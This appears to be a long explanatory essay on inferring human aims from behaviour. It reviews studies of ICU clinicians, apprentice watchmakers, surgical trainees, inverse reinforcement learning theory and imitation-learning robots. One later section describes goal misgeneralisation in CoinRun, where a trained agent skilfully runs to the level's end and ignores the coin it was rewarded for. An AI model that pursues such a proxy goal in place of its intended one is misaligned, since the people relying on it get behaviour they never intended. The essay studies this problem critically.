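Interviewing doctors can reveal some of what the record misses. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) inferred a reward from the records of 16,502 patients and showed it to an intensive-care specialist. He agreed that higher blood pressure and more urine were the goals. The reward also favoured healthier heart rate, lactate and creatinine levels, which the treatments don't directly target. Doctors may be implicitly protecting these too, which would be an objective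 they were unaware of, but the measurements may simply tend to improve along with blood pressure.

The specialist was not reviewing his own decisions, and he sometimes found a reason for a surprising result. The model's range for low blood pressure began at about 47, lower than he expected, but he thought a doctor might act at 55 to keep the pressure from falling to 47. Researchers would learn more by questioning the doctor who treated the patient, soon after the treatment. They could ask "What did you know that isn't in the chart?" to find missing information, and "What did you expect the drug to do?" to find a false belief. The adjustments that Benac and colleagues calculate could help them choose the patients and hours most worth asking about.

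Planned variation doesn't depend on what doctors can say about their aims. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of how to infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour, cites a 2022 proof that a reward inferred from demonstrations carries over to new environments if the demonstrations come from environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. This holds even if the demonstrations don't determine the reward completely. Misleading doctors about real patients to create such differences would be unethical, but simulated patients could be used instead.

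Suppose researchers ask doctors to treat a simulated patient whose chart shows everything there is to know. If the researchers presented the same patient twice, some weeks apart, random slips would show up as different treatments. If they changed only the blood pressure, a doctor who had been responding to it would change the treatment. To look for a false belief, they could tell a doctor how strongly a drug really acts. If she had given two units because she thought the drug was twice as strong as it is, she should now give four. If she still gives two, she may be holding back to limit side effects, which the researchers could test with a version of the drug that has none.

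## Apprentices whose mistakes look like aims

A doctor with a false belief about one drug can seem to want something she doesn't. Apprentices have many gaps in knowledge and manual skill, which practice gradually closes. An observer who assumes an apprentice is competent may therefore think her aims are changing when she is only getting better at the work.

Yao and Billard (2020), in *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination*, studied ten novices and five experts at a Swiss watchmaking school. The novices were first-year students. The experts had more than two years of practice, but only one was a professional, and the others were third- and fourth-year students.

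Participants had to fit a spring into a watch, pressing it down with a wooden stick in the left hand while pushing its foot into a slot with tweezers in the right. A sensor under the watch measured the force, and eight cameras tracked coloured dots on the hands and tools. Participants could turn the watch as they liked, and nobody told them how the researchers would judge their performance. The experts succeeded in 83% of their attempts and the novices in 58%.

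### What the watchmakers seemed to want

Yao and Billard scored each arm posture on three criteria. Dexterity was how freely the arm could move the hand from that posture. Force alignment was how much force the arm could deliver in the direction the task required, for a given effort at the joints. Comfort was how close the joints were to their resting angles. They then used a computer to find the weights on these criteria that best reproduced each person's posture, much as in the reaching studies.

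The two groups differed only in the right arm, which pushes the tweezers:

| Share of the total weight, right arm | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | 39% | 39% |
| Force alignment | 35% | 14% |
| Comfort | 26% | 47% |

Yao and Billard conclude that novices focus on meeting the task's demands, while experts aim for comfort. Yet the experts were also better aligned to apply force. They needed to push about 30 degrees away from the direction in which their arm transmitted force best, compared with 70 degrees for the novices. They achieved this by turning the watch rather than by using a different arm posture.

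The evidence that experts seek comfort comes mainly from the fitted weights. The experts' right arms scored slightly higher for comfort, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weights also have to add up to 100%, so a lower weight for force alignment means a higher weight for something else.

### New criteria or new abilities

One explanation is that training changes the criteria, so an experienced watchmaker really does care more about comfort. This is plausible for people who will work for hours at a time. The other explanation is that the criteria stay the same and the apprentice learns better ways to meet them.

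Suppose that a novice and an expert care equally about force alignment and comfort, and that each option scores as follows:

| | Force alignment | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch left as it is, arm relaxed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Watch left as it is, elbow raised | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Watch turned, arm relaxed | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Watch turned, elbow raised | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The novice hasn't thought of turning the watch, so she raises her elbow. The expert turns it and keeps his arm relaxed. Suppose an observer assumes that both know about turning and looks for weights on alignment and comfort that reproduce their arm postures. With the watch turned, raising the elbow gains 1 point of alignment and loses 3 of comfort, so it is worthwhile only for someone who gives alignment more than 75% of the weight. The observer will report that the novice cares far more about alignment than the expert, although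 both give it 50%.

Yao and Billard say they assumed that novices and experts had the same criteria and that learning changed only the weights. Their analysis therefore could not have found that ability had grown while the weights stayed the same. They also let the computer choose the watch's angle, as if everyone knew how to use it.

The weights alone do not seem to explain the angles. In the model, turning the watch affects alignment but not dexterity or comfort, so anyone who gave alignment any weight and knew what turning did should have turned the watch until the two directions roughly matched. The novices were about 70 degrees off. They may not have realised that turning would help, or they may have had a reason the model leaves out, such as wanting a clear view of the spring.

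Clamping the watch at the same angle for everyone would help decide between the explanations. If the researchers clamp it where the novice left it, an expert who still weights the two criteria equally will raise his elbow, because that totals 12 and keeping his arm relaxed totals 10. An expert who now gives comfort three-quarters of the weight will keep his arm relaxed, because that scores 6.5 and raising the elbow scores 5.5. The researchers could also clamp the watch at the expert's angle and see whether novices relax their arms. Both groups would need time to try different postures, as the walkers did with their exoskeletons.

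It would also help to follow the same apprentices for several years. The novices and experts in this study were different people, and students who prefer to work comfortably may be more likely to stay in watchmaking.

### Four trainees and their "strategies"

Speed and precision raise the same problem. *Towards Expert-Based Speed-Precision Control in Early Simulator Training for Novice Surgeons* (Dresp-Langley, 2018), a study of training for keyhole surgery, compared four beginners with a surgeon who had more than 30 years' experience. They watched a screen while using a forceps-like tool to place a small foam cube on five targets in order. A computer timed each round and counted how many pixels of the cube lay outside the centre of each target.

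Trainee A did 1,600 rounds and the others 640 each. The surgeon did a single session and had never used this simulator. These are the averages for the trainees' last sessions and the surgeon's only one:

| | Label | Seconds per round | Pixels off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | | 14.6 | 770 |
| Trainee A | Extreme speed focus | 4.8 | 1,146 |
| Trainee B | Speed focus | 6.4 | 905 |
| Trainee C | No clear focus | 8.9 | 1,278 |
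| Trainee D | Precision focus | 9.1 | 406 |

All four ended up faster than the surgeon, but only D was also more precise. Dresp-Langley concludes that trainers should encourage a focus on precision from the start, because speed will come with practice. The comparison favors D because D had already done hundreds of rounds. Four trainees are also too few to show that focusing on precision caused the difference.

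Dresp-Langley inferred each "strategy" label from a plot of that trainee's times against their errors, not from aims the trainee had stated. All the trainees had the same instructions, to be as precise and as swift as possible. She says that the reasons for the differences "are not known", and elsewhere describes such strategies as arising spontaneously and unconsciously. But she does not report asking the trainees what they were trying to do, so A may have chosen speed deliberately.

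Aims alone cannot easily explain the results. If all four had the same abilities, C could have done what B did and been both faster and more precise, whatever value C placed on each. B's results are also puzzling if each person minimises a simple weighted sum,

pixels off target + w × seconds

where w is the number of pixels that saving one second is worth. A's results have the lowest cost if w is above about 169, and D's have the lowest if it is below that. B's are never the lowest. A more complicated cost could explain B, but any cost that penalises both time and error fails to explain C.

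The trainees therefore probably differed in ability as well, or in how well they knew what they could achieve. D may have had better hand–eye coordination. Asking each trainee to do some rounds only for speed and others only for precision would help separate these explanations. If A could match D's precision when asked to, A's usual results would reflect a choice, but if A slowed down and still missed, the label "speed-focused" would be misleading.

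### A perfect planner and a perverse one

Such tests rely on an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that people who accept a goal try to achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on assumptions of this kind. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including any biases and mistakes:

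planner(reward) = policy

The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner could produce the same policy regardless of the reward.

Take an apprentice who can either turn the watch or leave it, and always leaves it:

| How she chooses | Reward for turning | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 0 | 1 |
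| Picks the worst option | 1 | 0 |
| Always leaves it, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the best option she has thought of, and hasn't thought of turning | 1 | 0 |

Every row implies that she will leave the watch alone. In the top row she prefers to leave it, while in the bottom row she would rather turn it and needs a lesson. The second row fits just as well, though it sounds absurd.

The second row is the top row with both parts reversed. Someone who always does the worst thing according to the opposite reward behaves exactly like someone who does the best thing according to the original one. In the noisy-rational model, this amounts to changing two signs, since

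exp(β × value) = exp((−β) × (−value))

A person who picks one option 73% of the time could have β = 1 and value it 1 point more than the alternative, or have β = −1 and value it 1 point less.

Watching the person in new situations reduces most of the ambiguities in earlier cases, but not this one, because the reversed pair predicts the same behavior in every situation. If the apprentice starts turning the watch after a lesson, the observer can rule out a fixed habit of not turning it. But someone who wanted to fit the spring badly, and was perversely bad at pursuing that aim, would also have started turning it.

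Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify her aim. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few characters to that program, so the reversed version is almost as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that she gets a reward for doing whatever she does.

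Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it has to specify which mistakes the person makes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference. They concede that program length depends on the programming language and call this part of their argument mostly qualitative, but the problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on this part.

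### Assumptions that rule out the absurd

People infer each other's aims and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An observer cannot get these assumptions from observation alone. For example, people assume that an apprentice watchmaker doesn't want her springs to fly across the room, so an observer can fairly rule out that aim from the start.

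Common sense helps less in choosing between the top and bottom rows of the table. An apprentice may leave the watch unturned because she prefers it that way or because she hasn't thought of turning it, and both explanations are ordinary. An assumption that excludes only absurd explanations would not decide between them.

The observer could learn more by giving the apprentice a task with a known goal, such as a prize for the best force alignment and nothing else. If she turns the watch, she knew how to use it, so her usual choice probably reflects something else she cares about. If she leaves it and strains her arm, she probably doesn't know. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to infer false beliefs about how a system responds to its controls. The method assumes that she wants the prize and that she chooses in much the same way when there is no prize. The second assumption could fail if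 the prize makes her think harder than usual.

Some evidence suggests that observers can learn people's biases along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers both at once for specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. They also cite a paper, then under review, that they call a promising first try. It starts with the noisy-rational model and adapts it to fit someone who is consistently irrational. But both methods still need assumptions about people. Evans's approach needs a list of possible biases, and the newer one assumes either that people are close to noisy-rational or that the observer has examples with known goals.

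### Inferring the goal from improvement

All of these approaches treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, but apprentices change theirs as they learn. Jacques may be clumsy in September and less clumsy in March, and the difference could show what he was trying to do. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that uses such changes. In the paper's example, Bob watches his friend Alice learn a board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob doesn't know the rules and can't speak their language, but if he can work out what Alice is getting better at, he may eventually play better than she does.

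The method assumes that each change in the learner's behaviour is an improvement according to a fixed reward, and it specifies what kind of improvement. At each stage, the learner works out how much each action would be worth if she carried on afterwards as she does now. She then chooses the better actions more often:

P₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α)

Here P₂ is her new policy, Q₁ is the value of taking an action and then following her old policy, and α measures how random her choices are.

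Suppose an apprentice can press the spring quickly or slowly. A quick press is worth 10 if she then keeps the stick down, and −10 if she lifts it too soon. A slow press is worth 4 either way. At first she lifts the stick too soon half the time, so a quick press averages 0 and she should press slowly. Once she keeps the stick down 90% of the time, a quick press averages 8 and she should switch to pressing quickly.

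An observer who assumed competence would think that she had first disliked speed and then come to like it. Jacq and colleagues' method takes account of how she would have handled the stick at each stage, so a single reward can explain both changes. (The example leaves out a small bonus for variety that their method includes in the values.)

If the observer knows two successive policies exactly, and knows how actions change the world, the reward follows from a formula:

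reward = α ln P₂(a | s) + αγ × average of D(s′)

D(s′) measures how much the learner's behaviour changed in the situation the action leads to. An action looks less valuable to her when she handles the next situation badly, and the second term compensates for this. The formula determines the reward only up to potential shaping, the same ambiguity that made the woman walking to the shops seem to love bridges.

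Jacq and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated agent learning to cross a grid. Its first policy scored −19.7 and its second 0.72. The observer inferred a reward from those two policies and trained another agent on it, which scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 recorded steps after each change and assumed the wrong value of α. The learners also used different methods:

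| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| As the method assumes | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| By a related method | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| By trial and error (Q-learning) | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| By random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did worse on average than the trial-and-error learner, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The other results show that the method can tolerate some false assumptions about how the learner improves. But all the learners were programs that really were pursuing the reward.

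### When improvement misleads

A human apprentice can break the assumption in several ways. She may stop improving, and then her behaviour provides no new information, or she may pick up a bad habit and get worse. She may also be copying her teacher, in which case her changes would show what the teacher does, including any mistakes, and not necessarily what she wants.

Practice can also improve things a trainee isn't aiming for. Dresp-Langley says trainees who focus on precision get faster without being told to. An observer who saw only that trainee D was getting faster might conclude that D wanted to be fast.

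The method has particular trouble with physical skill because it attributes every change to the learner's choices and treats the consequences of each action as fixed. If the apprentice in the example lifts the stick because her hand shakes, practice changes what happens when she tries to keep it down, but not what she chooses to do. The observer would have to measure how steady her hand was at each stage to avoid mistaking a steadier hand for a new preference.

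The assumption that the apprentice is improving rules out the reversed reward, since an apprentice with the opposite aim would be getting steadily worse. But this is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and nothing in the recording shows that the changes are for the better.

### What later methods require

Later methods need different information about the learner. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the numbers that define the learner's policy after each update, which is possible with a program but not with a human apprentice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only recorded behaviour, but assumes that the learner improves by a particular mathematical rule, in small steps whose size the observer knows. With a person, the observer would have to guess that size.

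In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make weaker assumptions and ask what an observer could learn in principle. In one of their examples, someone tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. A system that recommends films has to infer her preferences while she is still discovering them herself.

They first consider a learner with "no regret", which means that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn which action she prefers by guessing that her latest action is the best one, but generally can't learn how much she prefers it or how she ranks the alternatives. If she chooses only thrillers from the first day, she may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like all films equally, and watching her for longer won't show which.

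More is possible if she is noisy-rational and her estimates of the rewards get closer to the truth. The observer can then infer the rewards from how often she chooses each option, because her early mistakes make up a smaller and smaller share of the record. For example, suppose β is 1 and one option is really worth 1 point more than the other. She chooses at random 100 times before learning this, then picks the better option 73% of the time:

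| Choices observed | Share for the better option | Inferred difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 0.99 |

This result is encouraging for an observer who can wait, but it depends on the learner eventually getting the values right, which an apprentice who settles into a mistake never does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their results mathematically but do not test them on people. They acknowledge that the noisy-rational model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and leave better models of learners to future work.

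### Training and assessing people

A teacher who treats inferred weights as a lesson plan can give bad advice. Going by the experts' weights, she would tell novice watchmakers to care less about force alignment and more about comfort. A novice who then relaxed her arm without turning the watch would push even less effectively, and her alignment score in the invented example would fall from 7 to 2. It would be better to show her how to turn the watch and let her find a comfortable posture.

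Dresp-Langley proposes an automatic system that compares trainees with an expert while they practise. It would tell trainees who are fast but imprecise to slow down, those who are slow but precise to speed up, and those who are both slow and imprecise to keep going. An advantage is that the system doesn't need to know what anyone is aiming for, but its advice assumes that slowing down will improve precision.

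That is doubtful for trainee C, who was faster and less precise than the surgeon and so would get the same advice as A. B was both faster and more precise than C, so C's main problem may not have been speed. The system could check by asking C to do a few slow rounds. If the errors remained, C might need help with judging depth on the screen or handling the tool.

Examiners should be equally careful about calling a trainee careless. They can test trainees' ability by giving them all the same explicit goal, then look separately at what they do when left to choose. A trainee who is precise only when asked may need to hear why precision matters, whereas one who can't be precise even when asked needs practice.

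For many purposes, an examiner can measure skill without inferring aims. Liu, Wandeto and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporal modeling of grip forces captures proficiency in manual robot control*, used sensor gloves to record how hard a complete novice and an expert gripped the controls of a surgical robot. They hope to use such measurements to track trainees' progress. With only one person at each skill level, the differences could reflect personal style as much as skill, but a larger study could settle that without inferring what the trainees wanted.

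## Robots that take the wrong aim from a demonstration

An examiner who suspects that an apprentice has the wrong aim can ask her. A robot that has learned from people usually can't explain its aim, so engineers tend to judge what it has learned by how well it does the task. As a result, the robot may acquire an aim that its demonstrator never had, and people may still assume it has the demonstrator's aim because it did well in training.

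### A car that brakes when the brake light is on

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two imaginary cars that learn to drive from camera images by behavioural cloning. One car's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both cars reproduce the recorded actions well, but the one that sees the dashboard drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

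Suppose the recording has 1,000 moments, the driver brakes ten times for 30 moments each, and the light shows whether she was braking one moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when she starts or stops braking, which is 20 moments, so it matches 98% of her actions. A rule based on pedestrians that is wrong 5% of the time matches only 95%. Training will therefore favour the light rule, which will also score higher on recordings held back from training. But when the clone takes over, the light is off and comes on only if the clone brakes, so the clone never brakes.

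De Haan and colleagues used the cars as an illustration and ran their experiments on simple control tasks and Atari video games. They gave some clones the demonstrator's previous action as extra information. These clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well as clones without it, or never did as well. In Pong, they were better at predicting actions held back from training but scored fewer points. De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's driving simulation, in which clones given the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better but had about twice as many collisions, although the collision figures varied widely.

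Strictly speaking, such a clone has learned a wrong cue, not a wrong aim, because it doesn't represent aims. But an observer who inferred a reward from the same images could get the aim wrong by concluding that the driver likes to brake when the light is on.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that some researchers call this the latching problem, because the clone latches on to traces of past actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the images omit the hazard, the clone is in the same position as someone reading intensive-care records that omit blood pressure.

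De Haan and colleagues address this problem with an intervention test. They train one network that can act with any combination of its inputs switched off. With only two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, this gives four policies. They then find situations where these policies disagree most, such as a pedestrian ahead while the light is off, and ask the expert what to do. If no expert is available, they can try out the policies and favour the inputs that lead to the best results.

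The expert only has to brake or not brake. She doesn't need to know what she is responding to, so the method could identify a cue she is unaware of, as long as that cue is among the inputs.

*GABRIL* (2025) instead uses the demonstrator's gaze to help the network find the parts of the image that matter. Gaze also doesn't depend on what a driver can say, but it is an imperfect guide because people can look at things that don't affect their decisions and respond to things at the edge of their vision.

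### A coin at the end of the level

A machine can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

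Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The program kept its abilities in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. It had learned by trial and error, not from demonstrations. But recordings of a person playing the training levels would have been just as ambiguous, because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour in every one of those levels.

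The researchers had to rule out plain incompetence. Under their definition, a program has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new situation, and its behaviour there is more probable for a system that maximises some reward than for one that pursues none. The inferred goal is therefore one the program acts as if it has, and more than one goal may fit its behaviour. For example, the program might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, but further experiments favoured "move right".

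They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. So it may be misleading to say that the program has a single aim.

More varied training helped a great deal. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the program went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program that kept learning in levels with moved coins, but received no reward there, also came to pursue the coin. Some cases needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept using the location as a guide until they had spread the cheese over quite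 a large area.

The result from another maze is harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases). This was a mistake only if shape was supposed to matter rather than colour, and the training reward was consistent with either. A person demonstrating the task might never have considered which mattered. She would then have no unstated objective to infer, and would have to form a preference when asked.

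### What people think a learning robot wants

Anyone who watched the CoinRun program collect coin after coin in training could easily have concluded that its aim was to get coins. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer from watching a machine learn. They first interviewed nine people who watched videos of a program learning to cross a grid of ice with holes in it. One said that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

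That description may still have predicted the program's behaviour well. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so even a program rewarded only for reaching the exit benefits from avoiding holes. Someone could test which aim the program has by making the holes harmless. A program with safety as an aim in itself might still go around them, while one that aimed only to reach the exit could learn to take the shortest route.

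In the main study, 34 people recruited online watched two simulated robots early, midway and late in training. One robot was learning to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. At each stage, participants estimated how much of its task each robot had learned. Their estimates rose over time and followed actual progress quite closely. They correctly judged that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the pushing robot was ahead later.

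The mismatch was in the goals, not the progress. People said the pushing robot was trying to be accurate and place the box safely for the patient, but its reward depended only on distance and delivery. They said this even though the researchers had explained each robot's rewards beforehand. Because of that explanation, the study can't show how well people would have identified the goals on their own.

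People who watch a robot improve therefore seem to learn a good deal about how well it is doing and less about its goal. But all the videos came from the robot's training environment, where a wrong goal can produce the same behavior as the right one. A harder test would show people the CoinRun program in its training levels and ask where it will go if the coin moves. If they expect it to follow the coin, they have made the second error.

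### When the demonstrator is teaching

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, which first appeared in 2016, modelled this by assuming that a teacher prefers performances that would lead an observer to the right reward:

P(teacher performs j) ∝ P(observer infers R after seeing j)^α

Here R is the reward she wants to convey, and α measures how strongly she favours informative performances. The imagined observer believes she is only doing the task and interprets her actions using the noisy-rational model.

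Suppose a woman is crossing a room with an orange tile. Stepping on the tile is either safe or loses her 2 points, and she knows it is safe. The direct route avoids the tile, and a detour over it loses her 1 point for the extra effort. If she were only crossing the room, with β = 1, she would take the detour 27% of the time. An observer who initially thought the tile was equally likely to be safe or dangerous would be 43% confident that it was safe after seeing the direct route, and 85% confident after seeing the detour. If she were teaching the observer, with α = 1, she would take the detour 66% of the time, because 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.43) is 0.66.

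Ho and colleagues ran two online experiments with 60 people each. In one, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who had to show a partner where the reward was took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just collecting the reward. In the other, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Those who were teaching went out of their way to step on several safe colours, and some looped back and forth between them. A standard IRL program inferred the rewards more accurately from teaching than from ordinary performance, although it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

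That assumption can also mislead an observer. Suppose the observer in the orange-tile example considers a third possibility, that the woman enjoys stepping on orange and it is worth 2 points to her. If the observer starts out thinking all three possibilities are equally likely and doesn't know that she is teaching, it will conclude from the detour that there is a 70% chance she enjoys it. A robot that concluded this might seek out orange tiles after a lesson meant only to show they were safe. An observer may also make the opposite mistake, taking ordinary work for a lesson and treating an accident as part of the instruction.

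The teacher in the model must know the reward to choose a demonstration that conveys it, and Ho and colleagues told their participants which tiles were safe. People can't deliberately show an aim they are unaware of. The aim may still influence what they do while teaching, but they may also suppress it as they exaggerate the aims they know about. Recording people at work is therefore probably a better way to find such aims than asking them for a lesson.

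### What people leave out of instructions

Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, but people often leave out things the robot needs to know. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 750 instructions by showing 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks. They asked each person to write the instructions they would give another person. They divided each task into events, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and each event into an action, an object and a destination. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" covers four of the six parts of a two-event task because it leaves out both destinations.

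For tasks with a single event, people wrote 9.1 words on average and covered 95% of the parts. For tasks with three or more events, they wrote 15.8 words and covered 74%. The share of parts they named directly fell further, from 89% to 27%, because they used phrases like "all the yellow objects" that the listener has to work out from the scene.

Xu and Wu then tested three robot policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, on 120 simulated tasks. These are the results for the policy that did best overall, when each instruction still dealt with every event separately:

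| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| States every action, object and destination | 38.0% |
| Describes things by their place in the scene | 35.2% |
| States the result instead of the action | 33.5% |
| Omits objects and destinations | 26.9% |
| States only the purpose | 22.8% |

The policy performed fairly well when it could fill a gap from the scene, but much worse when it had to infer what the person wanted. Combining several events in one phrase also lowered success, and such gaps mattered more in larger tasks, where people say less.

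Success rates don't show which aim a robot had when it failed. Even with complete instructions, this policy failed 62% of the time. Another policy's success rate rose from 8.2% to 19.5% when the researchers gave it the same complete commands one at a time, which added no information about the aim, so some of the failures must have come from poor execution.

The omissions were also the easiest kind to repair, since people had just watched the task and could presumably have named every object if asked. The study did not count aims such as keeping a mug upright or staying clear of someone's face. People may leave those out more often, and an observer can't find them by checking for a missing object or destination.

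### Using words to rule things out

Even an incomplete instruction can help a robot interpret a demonstration. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm to deliver a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. The robot records each moment as 19 numbers describing the gripper, the person, the laptop and the table. With only a few demonstrations, some of these numbers will match the demonstrator's behaviour by coincidence, and the robot may learn a reward that depends on them.

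Hwang and colleagues had a large language model read the instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and mark which of the 19 numbers mattered. The robot then looks for a reward that makes the following total as small as possible:

misfit to the demonstrations + λ × (change in reward when an irrelevant number changes)

λ sets how much the second part counts. A reward that changes with the position of the person, for example, incurs a penalty if the instruction mentions only the laptop.

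The simulated people used to test the method could seek, avoid or ignore each of five things, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences if we leave out ignoring all five. An earlier method that also used language needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the new one to learn equally good rewards. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the chosen movements and the best available ones was 45% smaller with the new method than with the earlier one.

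The instruction may itself be vague, such as "Stay away" with nothing more. The language model then compares the demonstration with the shortest path and lists what the person may have been avoiding. The list included the right answer 76.4% of the time, but the test covered only six preferences, each with a single aim.

The method could do harm when a demonstration has more than one aim. Suppose the demonstrator says "Stay away from the laptop" and also keeps the hot coffee away from the person's face without realising it. The language model will probably mark the person's position as irrelevant, and training will then penalise any reward that depends on it. The method reduces the data it needs by assuming that whatever the instruction leaves out doesn't matter, so it tends to discard the aims that the demonstrator doesn't know about.

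The penalty doesn't rule such aims out, because enough demonstrations could outweigh it. Engineers could also treat a conflict between the penalty and the demonstrations as a warning. If a reward that includes the person's position fits the demonstrations far better than one that leaves it out, the robot should collect more evidence before ignoring the person's position.

### Robots that ask for another demonstration

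*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the opposite problem, an aim that the person knows about but doesn't demonstrate well. Someone carrying a cup past a laptop may be so busy keeping the cup upright that she passes the laptop at a different distance each time. A robot could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about the laptop.

Merker and colleagues extend the noisy-rational model by giving each aim its own reliability, βᵢ, as well as its own weight, θᵢ. The behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so when βᵢ is close to zero, almost any weight fits the behaviour. The same ambiguity exists between β and the gap in value, but here it arises separately for each aim.

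The robot finds aims that need more evidence by checking how much the demonstrations vary. Suppose one person passes the laptop at 30, 31, 29 and 30 cm, and another at 12, 45, 28 and 35 cm. Both average 30 cm, but the variance is 0.7 for the first and 193 for the second. The robot compares each variance with those of simulated people who attend to the distance and simulated people who don't. If the variance looks too high, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

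Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers told them that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. The robot then asked for three more demonstrations in one of three ways: without comment, after performing the task as it had learned it so far, or after naming the aim it was unsure about. The researchers made sure it always named the right aim.

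When the robot named the aim, the quality of the learned behaviour rose by 0.021 on average, measured as a share of the range between the worst and best movements. It fell by 0.018 when the robot made no comment and by 0.016 when it performed the task first. But the gain depended on the program treating the new demonstrations as informative mainly about the named aim. Without that step, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the aim, and the differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant. Naming the aim may therefore have helped mainly by changing how the program interpreted the new demonstrations.

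It also made people's demonstrations less consistent about the aims that the robot had not named, which supports the worry that people who concentrate on one aim may suppress others.

Another option is to let people inspect what the machine has inferred. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches someone use a web browser and turns her actions into a diagram of steps that she can edit. In one example, a shopper looks up a phone's specifications and then its reviews, and the program wrongly infers that the order matters, which she sees in the diagram and corrects. In a study with 12 people, the program captured what users wanted better than written prompts did. Inspecting the diagram is a good way to catch an aim that the machine has wrongly added, but a person is unlikely to notice that the diagram lacks an aim she doesn't know she has.

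### Asking someone who doesn't know the answer

The participants in Merker and colleagues' experiment knew all four aims, so it doesn't test whether asking helps people who are unaware of their own aims. But after watching the robot perform, they often misidentified which aim it had failed to learn. People who had never heard of the aim would presumably find it harder to identify.

Asking could even make things worse. Suppose a robot learning to catch tells a skilled fielder that it is unsure how to handle the angle of gaze. She may have a false belief about that angle, as some of the ball catchers did. If she changes her running to match that belief, the robot will get a worse demonstration along with a false explanation.

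The robot would probably never ask about such an aim anyway. If the aim governs her behaviour consistently, the variance will be low and the robot will treat the aim as well demonstrated. That is fine if the aim is on the list of candidates, but a language model first removes any that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. To find aims that people are unaware of, the robot could instead search for things that vary less than the task requires and that the demonstrator has never mentioned. It would then have to check that they were not by-products, like the corners in the packed boxes.

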